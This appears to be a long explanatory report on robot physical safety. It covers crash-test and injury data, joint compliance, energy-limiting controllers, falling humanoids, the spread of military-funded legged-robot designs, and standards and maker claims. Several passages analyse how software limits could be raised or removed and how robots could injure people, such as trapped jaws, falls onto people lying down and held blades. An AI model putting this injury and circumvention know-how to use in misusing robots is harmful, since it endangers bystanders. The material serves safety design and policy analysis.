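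Kim and Wensing found in *Proprioceptive Actuation Design for Dynamic Legged Locomotion* that the Cheetah robot's impact mitigation factor was comparable to those of four-legged robots with springs in their legs. The Cheetah ran at up to 13 mph (21 km/h) and jumped over an obstacle 46 cm high. It controlled the forces at its feet during contacts as short as 85 milliseconds, with peak forces of over 450 newtons.

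The factor describes how a leg responds to an impact, and the aim was to help the robot withstand its own footfalls. It doesn't measure how hard the motors can push. A leg that pushes on the ground with 450 newtons could push on a trapped person with similar force, which is more than three times the ISO limit for a squeeze on the chest.

### The DLR crash tests

Early papers on compliant joints estimated the joints' benefit with the Head Injury Criterion, a score from car crash testing. To compute it, engineers take a stretch of the collision lasting up to 36 milliseconds, average the head's acceleration over it, raise the average to the power 2.5 and multiply by the stretch's duration in seconds. The score is the highest value for any such stretch. Scores up to 650 count as very low injury, and a score of 1,000 corresponds to a 20% chance of serious injury.

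*Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) noted that two pioneering papers had calculated the Head Injury Criterion with the wrong units. The formula needs acceleration in multiples of gravity, but the papers used metres per second squared. Because the formula raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, this makes the score about 300 times too high, so ordinary arm speeds looked much more dangerous to the head than they are.

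Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) then measured real collisions. At the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC, they drove DLR's 14 kg Lightweight Robot III into a standard crash-test dummy at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Certified tests cost up to 1,000 euros per impact, so they built a simplified dummy head to test three KUKA industrial arms weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg.

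All the robots scored low. The light arm stayed in the lowest quarter of the best band in the European car rating, and scored about 29 in a simulation at 2 metres per second. In *Injury Evaluation of Human-Robot Impacts*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues report that the 2,350 kg robot scored 135 at 2.9 metres per second and 246 at 3.7. These scores correspond to a 1.2% and a 3.6% chance of serious injury.

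At speeds up to 2 metres per second, the 235 kg and 2,350 kg robots scored almost the same. Once a robot is much heavier than a head, extra mass hardly matters, because the head bounces away at a speed that depends on the robot's speed. Haddadin and colleagues compare a blow from an infinitely heavy robot to running into a wall at the same speed. In their model, an effective mass of 17 kg produces 90% of the highest possible force. By the same formula, the light arm's 4 kg produces about 70%, and an arm would need an effective mass of only 1.3 kg to bring the force down to half. Cutting reflected inertia therefore reduces impact force mainly in arms that are already light.

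The light arm also hit a volunteer in the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 metres per second, and in the head at up to 1.5 metres per second, without causing injury. The robot was programmed to keep moving despite the collision.

But the Head Injury Criterion is a poor guide to less severe injuries. Haddadin and colleagues measured contact forces in the kilonewton range, enough to break facial bones. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, a heavy robot could fracture most facial bones at speeds between 0.5 and 1 metre per second.

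Mass matters far more when the person cannot move away. The table below gives simulated results for a head or chest trapped against something solid and struck at 2 metres per second while the robot brakes as hard as it can. The jaw figures come from the 2009 paper, and the chest figures from Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

| Robot | Weight | Effective mass | Force on trapped upper jaw | Compression of trapped chest |
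|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR Lightweight Robot III | 14 kg | 4 kg | 1,200 N | 14 mm |
| KUKA KR3 | 54 kg | 12 kg | 2,200 N | 31 mm |
| KUKA KR6 | 235 kg | 67 kg | 5,100 N | 66 mm |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 23,600 N | 228 mm |

The upper jaw breaks at about 660 newtons, so all four robots could break it, although at 1 metre per second the light arm would press with only about 600 newtons. The largest robot would crush the chest and kill the person. As a demonstration, the team cracked a coconut with the 235 kg robot. A coconut breaks at about the same force as a human forehead.

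The light arm can also be dangerous when it moves slowly. As a robot arm straightens, the same joint torque produces more and more force along the line of the arm. In theory the force has no upper limit when the arm is completely straight. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that a rigid version of their arm could break a trapped person's upper jaw if contact began as much as 27 cm before the arm was fully straight. Collision detection set to trigger at 10% of the joints' maximum torque reduced that distance to about 2 cm. In a fuller simulation with a more sensitive setting, the arm always stopped in time. Collision detection is therefore very useful against slow crushing, provided it is switched on.

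### Why joint springs do little in the first milliseconds

When the light arm hit the dummy's head at 2 metres per second, the impact peak lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds. The torque in the arm's joints didn't begin to rise until the peak was almost over, so the motors contributed almost nothing to it. The arm had no deliberately added springs, but its gears and torque sensors flex slightly, which was enough to isolate the rotors from the impact. When Haddadin and colleagues simulated softer joints, the head-injury score stayed the same.

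A rough calculation with the much softer spring from MIT's test actuator shows why. Suppose the spring drives an arm half a metre long, and the tip is moving at 2 metres per second when it hits a head and stops. In the next 8 milliseconds, the rotor's side of the spring can get at most 16 mm ahead of the tip, which adds about 2 newtons to the force of the blow. Nearly all the force comes from the arm's own structure, so an even softer spring could remove only some of those 2 newtons.

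Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2008) found that instant collision detection would not have lowered the injury scores for a hard blow to the head either, because the motors cannot take energy out of the arm quickly enough. This agrees with Svarny and colleagues' tests of sensing skins.

These results apply to arms that already have some give in their joints. In a stiff, heavy industrial robot, the rotors' inertia does add to the impact, which fits Haninger and Surdilovic's finding that motor inertia can raise the bound on peak force by half. Springs should also help more when the rotor's effective mass exceeds the arm's. The Pisa group's calculations assumed a rotor with an effective mass of 1.2 kg driving a link of only 0.1 kg, so isolating the rotor removed over 90% of the moving mass from the collision. A softer joint might also reduce the force on soft parts of the body, where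 contact lasts longer than it does with the skull.

### Stored energy and peak speed

Springs can also make a robot more dangerous, because they store energy and release it quickly. Haddadin and colleagues point out that a robot with elastic joints can move its links faster than its motors alone could drive them.

The simplest case is a motor that starts turning at a steady speed while the arm is at rest. Ignoring friction, and assuming the motor is strong enough to hold its speed, the movement goes like this:

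1. The arm lags behind, so the spring stretches and pulls it forward.
2. When the arm has caught up with the motor's speed, the spring is at its most stretched and is still pulling.
3. The arm keeps accelerating until the spring is slack. By then it is moving at twice the motor's speed.

If the motor first swings the arm backwards at full speed and then reverses, the arm can reach three times the motor's speed. People do something similar when they draw back an arm before throwing. When an arm's speed doubles, it hits twice as hard and carries four times the energy.

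Haddadin and colleagues conclude that in the worst case, at full speed, a compliant joint is more dangerous than a stiff one and needs extra control and planning measures to keep it safe. A stiff joint can turn no faster than the motor's top speed divided by the gear ratio, whatever the software commands. This is one of the few built-in limits on speed, and a spring in the joint weakens it because the top speed then depends on how the controller times the movement.

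Springs also protect the robot when it hits something. In the DLR tests, impacts at 1 metre per second and above pushed the joints past their rated torque for several milliseconds. Softer joints would have protected the gears without making the impact any safer for the person. This added durability also means that somebody using the robot as a weapon could strike harder and more often before it broke.

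Low gearing also raises the arm's top speed. Suppose the small motor from the earlier example produces 1 newton-metre and has a top speed of 3,000 revolutions per minute. With 100:1 gearing, a point half a metre from the joint can move at no more than 1.6 metres per second. With 6:1 gearing, the theoretical limit is 26 metres per second. The motor is too weak to reach that speed in one swing, but over half a turn of the joint it could bring an arm with an effective mass of 1 kg to about 6 metres per second. The arm would then have about 19 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 6 joules for the 100:1 arm and its rotor at their top speed.

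The comparison reverses when the arm traps someone. At half a metre, the same motor can press with 200 newtons through the high gearing but only 12 through the low. Low gearing therefore limits sustained force, as long as the motor stays small. But a robot usually has to lift things or carry its own weight, so designers who lower the gearing also fit stronger motors.

### From military research to cheap robot dogs

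Low-geared leg actuators spread quickly, and military money paid for much of the early work. Wensing and colleagues developed the Cheetah's actuators under a contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026), a Reuters report, traces the design's later history and draws on interviews with three of the researchers and a former defence official.

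From 2010 to 2020 the US Army Research Laboratory funded an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories to work on robots. Its members included MIT, the University of Pennsylvania, Boston Dynamics and the arms maker General Dynamics Land Systems. In 2016 a team at Penn that included Gavin Kenneally built on MIT's work. They got rid of heavy central gearboxes and put the motors in the robot's legs, so the legs could better sense the ground and respond to it. MIT's Mini Cheetah, a stronger robot that could do backflips, followed in 2019.

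Ben Katz, who worked on MIT's Mini Cheetah robot, published a master's thesis describing its actuators in detail a few months before MIT presented the robot. Within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies on AliExpress, an online marketplace. He had decided against manufacturing the actuators because there seemed to be no market for them.

Wang Xingxing founded the Chinese company Unitree in 2016. His master's thesis, from the same year, cited the work at MIT and Penn and listed defence, security, family and education among the possible uses. Katz told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched the Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Joao Ramos, another researcher from the MIT laboratory, agreed that Unitree had copied the shape and structure, but credited it with the engineering that turned a research robot into a mass-produced one. Unitree says on its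 website that it developed its motors, gearing and controllers independently, and it did not respond to Reuters. Martina found nothing underhanded in Unitree's use of the research, which the American teams had published openly to advance the field.

Unitree's Go2, launched in 2023, costs $1,600. The company sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025. Kenneally commercialised the same line of research through Ghost Robotics in Philadelphia. Ghost charges more than $165,000 for its Vision 60 robot and has delivered roughly 1,000, most of them to armed forces and government agencies. Its first customer was the US Navy's special warfare command. People have since mounted weapons on robots from both companies, as a later section describes.

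The design was already widely available when the US government acted. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, and in July the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of future foreign-made models of humanoid and four-legged robots. Neither measure withdraws the published designs or recalls the robots already sold. None of the American researchers who spoke to Reuters thought the work should have been secret, but they wanted more help with manufacturing.

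Low reflected inertia makes a leg gentler in an accidental collision, and it also lets the leg absorb a hard landing and feel its way over rubble. Soldiers want those abilities as much as civilian buyers do. Makers therefore have a commercial reason to adopt this kind of compliance even without a safety rule, but it doesn't distinguish a civilian robot from a military one.

### What compliance restricts

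Springs and low gearing physically limit how much the motors add to the first moments of a blow, no matter who controls the robot. They don't reduce the mass of the arm or of anything it carries, and they don't guarantee a low speed.

Back-drivability helps a trapped person only when the power is off or the controller is set to yield. The person can then easily push back a low-geared leg. If the controller resists, they have to overcome the full force of the motors, which is hundreds of newtons in a robot like the Cheetah. A power cut or an emergency stop that leaves the joints free would let the person push the leg away again, but an attacker has no reason to trigger one.

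Many robots also imitate compliance in software. Kim, Llado and Sentis (2015), in *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms*, built a wheeled base that measures the torque in its drivetrain and, when it detects a collision, moves away like a light object that has been pushed. Two numbers in the controller set its apparent mass and damping. The base needs about 100 milliseconds to detect a collision and reverse, at least ten times as long as the force peak in DLR's head impacts, but it can still shorten a squeeze or a shove. Because this limit is configured in software, someone can remove it by changing the two numbers.

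A leg like the Cheetah's could score well on impact mitigation and still be much too strong for Class I, ISO's category for very weak robots.

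## Energy and power budgets, from robot arms to humanoids

An energy budget is a cap on the energy a robot may hold or pass to a person. Researchers have set it in software at about a joule for an arm bolted to a bench. A full-size humanoid can release several hundred joules by falling over, and no controller setting can remove that energy.

### Why designers cap energy as well as force

The force limit for a blow implies an energy limit. In the two-mass collision model, flesh pressed with the limiting force of 280 newtons stores 1.6 joules at the chest but only 0.52 joules at the back of the hand, which is three times as stiff.

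Energy is also easier to work with than force. Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that force control needs sensors that measure the size and direction of each contact force, and torque control needs a measurement or estimate at every joint. Many robots have neither. The controller can calculate energy from the robot's joint positions, speeds and masses, and the result doesn't depend on the direction of a possible blow.

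The evidence linking energy to injury is patchy, though. Zanella and colleagues cite tests in which the energy needed to break a skull varied less with loading speed than measures such as peak force did. But most such figures come from cadavers, dummies and accident reconstructions, and they provide little information about mild injuries. Energy also doesn't account for the shape of the contact, so a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results.

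An energy cap protects least against squeezing. Pressing on a trapped hand with 500 newtons stores about 1.7 joules in the flesh, and maintaining that force for ten minutes adds no more mechanical energy. So an energy budget can only supplement a force limit.

Power, the rate at which a robot delivers energy, also matters. A robot that puts 10 joules into someone's shoulder over ten seconds delivers 1 watt, which is a slow push, while the same 10 joules in a hundredth of a second is 1,000 watts. Zanella and colleagues conclude from recent research that a robot can stay within its energy limit and still make sudden, hazardous movements if its power is uncapped. But a power cap alone doesn't limit force. Power is force times speed, so a robot that is barely moving can press very hard while delivering almost no power.

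### A cap on kinetic energy

The simplest controller computes the arm's kinetic energy many times a second and weakens its own commands as the total nears a limit. Saqib and colleagues built a version that also counts potential energy. An ordinary controller pulls each joint towards its target as a spring would, and resists speed as a damper would. That imaginary spring holds energy, and the motors will turn it into motion if an obstacle gives way. Their controller works like this:

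1. It adds the arm's kinetic energy to the energy in the imaginary springs. Call the total L.
2. It calculates a factor r = 1 / (1 + (L/β)^α), where β is an energy somewhat below the limit and α sets how sharply the controller reacts.
3. It uses r to scale down the stiffness of the springs, so the arm pulls less hard as L rises.
4. If the kinetic energy alone gets close to the limit, it adds damping.

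With β at 80% of the limit and α at 10, r is 0.99 at half the limit, and the arm behaves normally. At the limit, r is about 0.1.

The fourth step deals with people who push the robot. With its springs weakened, the arm would offer little resistance and could swing out of control. Damping counters this, but too much would make it hard for someone pinned by the arm to push it away. Saqib and colleagues tested the controller on TALOS, a full-size humanoid, in simulation and on the real robot, and it limited energy and yielded to pushes as intended.

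Choosing the limit is harder than enforcing it. Some researchers require the arm's whole kinetic energy to stay below what the flesh can absorb. Zanella and colleagues object that this treats every collision as if the person were pinned. Under that rule, an arm with an effective mass of 6 kg could move at only 0.42 metres per second near a hand. If the hand is free to recoil, the same force limit allows 1.38 metres per second and 5.8 joules. An operator who wants a faster robot can argue for an energy budget eleven times as large without disputing the pain data. Whether the larger budget is safe depends on whether something, such as a table, would stop the hand from recoiling.

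### An energy tank

An energy tank limits how much work the controller can make the motors do. The tank is only a number in software, a running account of energy. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, describe the standard version:

1. A supervising program sets the starting level, for example 1 joule.
2. The controller multiplies the torque it is commanding by the speed of the joint. This gives the power going into the arm, and the controller subtracts that energy from the tank.
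3. When the motors brake the arm, energy flows back and the level rises.
4. If the level drops below a small threshold and is still falling, the controller's commands go to zero. They resume when energy flows back or the supervisor adds more.

Some designs also refill the tank with energy that the controller's damping has removed from the robot. *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (2022) does this for flying robots that push on things, returning an adjustable share of the dissipated energy to the tank. Refilling makes the starting level a less reliable cap, since the robot can draw more energy over a whole task than the tank held at the start.

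An empty tank doesn't stop the robot. If a controller pushes a 1 kg mass with a steady 1 newton from a 1-joule tank, the tank empties after 1.4 seconds, when the mass has travelled a metre and is moving at 1.4 metres per second. The mass then coasts, keeping the joule as kinetic energy. An arm whose weight is separately compensated would drift in the same way. The cut-off is useful if the arm is pressing on somebody, because the pressing ends, but it can also interrupt a job halfway. The flying-robot design avoids an abrupt cut-off with "power valves", which throttle energy-draining commands as the tank's level falls.

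Engineers invented the energy tank to keep robots stable. A robot is passive if it never puts out more energy than it has stored or received. A passive robot stays stable in contact with any passive object, which helps because the designer rarely knows what the robot will touch. The proof of passivity holds for any finite amount of energy in the tank, including 500 joules.

The tank has no effect on what the robot does until its level nears zero, so a full tank guarantees stability but not safety. In their January 2026 review, Zanella and colleagues say that an overfilled tank becomes merely a trick for proving passivity, and that a passive robot with a lot of stored energy can still release it in a dangerous burst. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) had already made the same criticism. With an overfilled tank, a designer could truthfully call a robot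 "energy-limited" even if the limit were hundreds of times what a person can safely absorb.

The remedy is to start the tank with less energy than would hurt someone and to limit the power flowing out with a valve. But a tank small enough to be safe may run out before the robot finishes its job. Zanella and colleagues also describe a recent design that can tightly bound either the energy or the power at any moment, but not both, which makes it difficult to check against ISO's limits.

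### A control barrier function

A control barrier function is a formula that measures how far a robot is from a forbidden state. The controller uses it as a filter, changing a command only if it would bring the robot too close too quickly. Califano, Logmans and Roozing applied this filter to the energy of a robot arm in *Limiting Kinetic Energy Through Control Barrier Functions* (2024).

Their function is h = K_max − K, the energy cap minus the arm's current kinetic energy. The arm is within its budget as long as h is zero or more. The filter requires h to fall no faster than γh, where γ is a number the designer picks. Since K_max is fixed, this means

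dK/dt ≤ γ(K_max − K).

The left side is the net power going into the arm's motion. With a cap of 1 joule and γ = 50 per second, an arm at rest may take in up to 50 watts. The limit falls to 25 watts at half a joule, 5 watts at 0.9 joules and zero at the cap. With γ = 1, an arm at rest may take in only 1 watt, so it speeds up very gently. The rule therefore limits power as well as energy, but only the power that goes into motion. An arm pressing on something immovable gains no kinetic energy, so the filter does not intervene.

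The filter runs a thousand times a second, each time computing the joint torques closest to the requested ones that satisfy this inequality. Califano and colleagues proved that its corrections, taken together, only remove energy from the arm. The filter doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so that controller can be a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

They tested the filter on a Franka Emika Panda arm. The main controller pulled the hand towards its target like a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, and the team suddenly moved the target 40 cm. The arm reached 2.3 joules without the filter but stayed within the 1-joule cap with it, and a lower γ kept it further below the cap.

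In a second test, the arm pulled on a string with 50 newtons until the team released the string, as if the robot had slipped off a surface it was pushing against. The imaginary spring held 6.25 joules on release. With the filter off, about 1.7 joules of this became motion. With the filter on and γ = 50, the arm briefly went slightly over its cap, probably because the motors could not change torque fast enough.

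People can also push the arm over its budget. The team switched off the main controller, set the cap at 0.3 joules and pushed the arm by hand. The arm exceeded the cap even with the filter on, though only slightly when the filter included an estimate of the push. Their theory predicts that a steady push of P watts leaves the arm P/γ joules over the cap if the filter doesn't account for it, and measurements matched this. A 10-watt push would put the arm 0.2 joules over at γ = 50 but 2 joules over at γ = 5, so the value that gives the gentlest motion also lets a push take the arm furthest over the cap.

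These are good results for a safety layer against bugs and clumsy controllers, but they depend on an accurate model of the robot's mass. If the gripper picks up a 3 kg hammer and nobody updates the model, an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg carries twice the energy the filter calculates. K_max is also a configured limit, which Califano and colleagues expect a planning or vision system to set from moment to moment, for example according to how close people are. That would make the robot more useful, but any program that can lower the limit when a person approaches can presumably also raise it.

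### Budgets in the hardware

A designer can also keep energy low by fitting small motors, and Japan used motor power to decide which robots its safety rules covered. The Japanese government introduced its rules for industrial robots in 1983, after a series of accidents. Saito, Hoshi and colleagues (2015) explain in *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots* that the rules relied on keeping people away from running robots. A 1983 notice exempted any machine whose largest drive motor had a rated output of 80 watts or less. Robots with a more powerful motor had to have a fence, according to Kawasaki Robotics' customer newsletter, *e-News No. 25* (2013).

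On 24 December 2013, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2013) announced that robots above the 80-watt threshold no longer always needed a fence. People could work beside one if the employer's risk assessment showed that contact no longer put workers in danger, or if the robot met ISO 10218 and had the paperwork to prove it. The threshold survived as an exemption, although it is often described as abolished. JARA (2018), a summary of the rules from Japan's robot industry association, still listed it almost five years later.

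A ministry notice issued with the change distinguished between built-in and configured limits. ISO was still working on its contact limits. Under the notice, once ISO published them, a robot whose structure, rather than its controls, kept its force and energy below the limits would be an example of a machine that posed no danger from its force or energy. But the ISO route also accepts a monitored safety function in place of a design too weak to exceed the limits, which in practice let in robots that depend on their settings.

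Giving up the simpler test had a drawback, because anyone can read a motor's rating off a plate, while the quality of a risk assessment depends on the person who makes it. When Saito and colleagues surveyed 36 robot makers and 14 users in 2011, 42% of respondents expected to allow people and robots to work together. Yet 44% of the makers and 36% of the users did not collect information on accidents, and the researchers doubted that such firms could list all the hazards.

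Still, 80 watts is a crude limit. A 2015 presentation on the ministry's website gives 150 newtons as the old rule of thumb for an 80-watt robot, which corresponds to a speed of 0.53 metres per second. If the same motor were geared down to move the arm at 0.1 metres per second, it could push with 800 newtons, ignoring friction. Energy can also build up, since half a second at 80 watts puts 40 joules into a swinging arm, 25 times the energy in the chest example. The threshold applied to the largest motor, so a robot with six joints could have six such motors. The rating also describes continuous output, which most servo motors can exceed for a few seconds.

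Springs that carry the arm's weight allow even smaller motors. In *Design Considerations and Robustness to Parameter Uncertainty in Wire-Wrapped Cam Mechanisms*, Johnston, Orekhov and Simaan (2023) designed a mechanism in which a wire wraps around a shaped wheel and stretches a spring as the joint turns. The wheel's shape makes the spring's pull at least approximately match the arm's weight at each angle. They consider low-powered motors most valuable when the control system fails completely.

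Balancing an arm's weight can reduce the force the arm can press with by a larger share than it reduces the motor torque needed. Suppose a 5 kg arm reaches 0.8 metres, has its centre of mass halfway along and must hold 2 kg at full reach. Without balancing, the shoulder motor needs about 35 newton-metres, more than half of it to hold up the arm itself. If the arm swings down onto someone, its weight adds to the motor's force, and the hand can press with 69 newtons. With perfect balancing, the motor needs only 16 newton-metres, and the hand can press with no more than 20 newtons in any direction.

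That arm can still lift only 2 kg. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that working beside people calls for weak motors, while lifting heavy equipment calls for payload and reach. Balancing spares the motors from holding up the robot's own weight, but they still have to lift the load. The springs also store energy, and an arm that lost some of its weight, for example if someone removed the gripper, would tend to rise.

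The other two options are low mass and a weak power supply. Halving the moving mass halves the energy at a given speed, although a controller can restore that energy by moving the robot 41% faster. A 100-watt supply limits how fast the robot can keep adding energy, but it only loosely limits the energy of a single blow. The supply can deliver 20 joules in a fifth of a second, and capacitors or springs can release stored energy much faster than the supply filled them.

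All these built-in limits protect better against repurposing than a limit set in a controller does, but they are looser, and most allow far more than 1 joule.

### How much energy a falling humanoid has

A legged robot can release energy by falling, even with its motors off. If a humanoid weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, its gravitational potential energy relative to the floor is mass times gravity times height, or 60 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 530 joules. That is more than 300 times the energy in the chest example.

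| Situation | Energy |
|---|---|
| Flesh of the chest at the ISO limit for a blow | 1.6 J |
| Arm with an effective mass of 6 kg at 1 m/s | 3 J |
| 60 kg humanoid walking at 1 m/s | 30 J |
| The same humanoid toppling, 30° from upright | 71 J |
| The same humanoid toppling, 60° from upright | 265 J |
| The same humanoid, all of its height lost | 530 J |

Not all of this energy reaches a person. The robot's body is thick enough that its centre of mass stops perhaps 10 cm above the floor, which reduces the energy released by about 60 joules. The floor absorbs some of the energy through the feet and whatever else lands first, and the robot's joints and frame absorb some more. A robot that manages to crouch as it falls can use its motors as brakes. If it hits someone who is standing, part of the energy goes into knocking them backwards rather than damaging tissue.

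A standing person would also be hit early in the robot's fall. The robot can be modelled as a stiff, uniform pole 1.8 metres tall that pivots at its feet. After it has tipped 30 degrees, its head has moved 0.9 metres sideways and is travelling at 2.7 metres per second, with an effective mass of 20 kg. In the two-mass model, a blow to a chest that is free to recoil would put about 47 joules into the flesh and any padding on the robot. That is less than a tenth of the 530 joules but still about 30 times the chest limit. A toddler on the carpet or a patient in a low bed would be much worse off, because the robot would have fallen further and they could not recoil.

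The controllers described above offer little help here. Saqib and colleagues leave gravity out of their energy total because they assume the controller is holding the robot up. An empty tank cuts the motors, which makes an arm harmless or nearly so but would make a standing humanoid collapse. Califano, Rashad and colleagues also note that periodic locomotion, which includes walking, needs a constant supply of energy. At 100 watts of mechanical power, a 1-joule tank would last a hundredth of a second. A designer could keep separate budgets for the arms and the legs, but the legs would need a large one.

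The energy of a robot's fall depends on its weight and height, so weaker motors don't reduce it. This is the best argument for machines the size of Sprout, which would fall with about 120 joules if its centre of mass is at half its height. Low weight is a built-in limit that still applies when someone misuses the robot. Someone who takes control of a heavy humanoid can hurt a person lying on the floor by making it fall on them, without a weapon or extra force.

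### Standards for robots that can fall over

Existing standards mostly leave this hazard out. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without actively balancing. BSI, the British standards body, notes that in workplaces, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites.

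A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial robots that must actively balance and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that the committee avoided the word "humanoid" because the industry could not agree on what counts as one. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft out for consultation, an early stage with at least one full international vote still to come. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, which she considers fast.

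The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, so it doesn't cover homes, shops or military uses. It covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, the same wording that fits deliberate harm poorly in ISO 12100. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls. That could matter because humanoids often still need a person to operate them remotely, according to a September 2026 press release from the International Federation of Robotics, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

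A humanoid in a home or shop would come under ISO 13482, published in 2014. A draft revision sets requirements for physical contact between service robots and people and adds material on the reliability of safety functions. It reached the final-draft stage on 24 July 2025. The final vote normally takes eight weeks, but ISO still listed the revision at that stage in June 2026, so it has been delayed.

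China is working on a larger set of rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan for at least 100 standards by 2028, covering safety and many other subjects. The plan includes a system of unique identifiers for humanoids, which might help investigators trace a robot after an attack but would not make it weaker. Companies are already selling humanoids before these standards are in place. They sold about 7,000 full-size ones worldwide in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and the Chinese government wants the capacity to deploy them by the ten thousand by the end of 2026.

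### What makers have promised

Until those standards exist, buyers depend mostly on what the makers tell them. Of the well-known companies, 1X has the strongest case that its hardware is physically safe. Its home robot NEO weighs 30 kg, half as much as the robot in the fall example. Its motors pull on tendon-like cords that run across the joints, so less heavy gearing moves with the limbs. That lowers the effective mass of a hand or forearm and the energy in an accidental bump. If NEO's centre of mass is also about 0.9 metres up, a fall would release about 265 joules.

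Tendons still transmit force, so NEO depends on software to limit how hard it squeezes. Although the robot is light, it can lift as much as an adult weighs, which makes it strong enough to do deliberate harm.

When Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot, later named Optimus, in August 2021, he said that Tesla was designing it at the mechanical level so that people could run away from it and most likely overpower it. The robot was to weigh 57 kg, move at up to 5 miles per hour (2.2 metres per second) and deadlift 68 kg. Most healthy adults can outrun a robot at that speed, at least for a while, but many could not overpower one that lifts 68 kg, and children and frail people could do neither.

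The prototype Tesla showed a year later weighed 73 kg. The company also showed one of its actuators lifting a half-tonne concert piano, a load of about 4,900 newtons. A leg actuator works close to the joint, where leverage is poor, so the foot would push with much less force. Even so, an actuator that strong is hard to reconcile with a robot whose mechanics would let most people overpower it. Tesla could still keep the speed half of the promise with a software cap, but Musk described a mechanical limit.

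Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, another American maker of humanoids, sued the company in November 2025. He alleges that he warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure dismissed him shortly after he raised his concerns in writing. Figure said that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court.

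The claim about the robot's strength is physically unsurprising, though that doesn't show who is right about the dismissal. In simulations, even DLR's 14 kg arm could break a trapped person's jaw, and a humanoid strong enough for warehouse work could well do the same. It is more useful for a buyer to ask what keeps the robot from using that strength and how the company tested that safeguard. If the robot gashed a door as Gruendel describes, it would mean that the software failed to limit hardware capable of the damage.

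### Whether low power will last

Commercial pressure favours faster and stronger robots. The International Federation of Robotics lists the lack of a strong business case among the main obstacles for humanoids, especially in industry, and the obvious way to improve that case is to move more goods per hour. An arm with an effective mass of 2 kg carrying a 3 kg parcel has 1.6 joules of kinetic energy at 0.8 metres per second and 10 joules at 2 metres per second. Changing the motor or gearing does not avoid this increase, because the energy is in the moving parcel and arm.

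Figure's products show both trends. When the company announced Figure 03 in October 2025, it advertised soft textile covers, foam where fingers could get caught, and 9% less mass than the previous model, but also actuators that could run twice as fast. If the limbs moved twice as fast, the lighter robot would hit with about 3.6 times the energy. Running speeds have also risen. Unitree's H1 humanoid had reached 3.3 metres per second by early 2024, 50% faster than the top speed Musk promised.

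Low mass has the best chance of lasting, because makers want it for reasons unrelated to safety. A lighter robot runs longer on a battery, costs less to ship and breaks less when it falls. Low motor power is harder to preserve. Customers who want heavier payloads push makers toward more powerful motors, and the drafts now in progress, unlike Japan's old rule, are not known to reward a maker for staying under a fixed number of watts. Humanoids will therefore probably be light for their strength and rely on settings to limit it.

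## What force limits cannot stop: sharp tools, held objects and deliveries

Force and energy limits are mostly designed for blunt contact, but a knife or a screwdriver concentrates the same push on a much smaller area. A force of 100 newtons over 1 cm² produces a pressure of 1 newton per square millimetre, about half of ISO's limit for a squeeze on the back of the hand. The same force over 1 mm² exceeds that limit more than 50 times over. To stay within the limit with a 1 mm² tip, the robot could push with no more than 1.9 newtons, about the weight of an apple.

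Nobody has shown that 1.9 newtons would be safe either, because ISO didn't set its limits for sharp points. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues, 2024) notes that the limits are based on contact areas of at least 1 cm², and that the standards advise designers to avoid contact with edges and corners. A robot would also have difficulty checking the pressure, because the torque sensors in its joints register force but not area. A push of 50 newtons gives much the same reading whether it comes from the heel of the hand or the tip of a knife.

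### DLR's experiments with blades

After its crash tests with blunt robots, the DLR group tested sharp tools. In *Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2011) fitted the 14 kg Lightweight Robot III with a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver. They glued each tool into a rigid mounting so that the handle would not give and soften the contact.

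The first target was a block of silicone. The arm moved the kitchen knife towards a programmed end point 8 cm inside the block at 0.25 metres per second, the speed that ISO 10218 then recommended for robots working near people. With collision detection off, the knife went in 3.5 cm and the contact force reached 220 newtons. Silicone differs from flesh, so the depth doesn't predict how deeply the knife would cut a person. But the force was below the 280 newtons that ISO allows for a blunt blow to the chest.

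Most of the energy came from the motors after the knife had touched the block. If the force rose steadily as the knife went in, the push took nearly 4 joules. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg carries only about 0.13 joules of kinetic energy at that speed. Capping kinetic energy or lowering the speed would therefore have made little difference unless something also stopped the motors from pushing.

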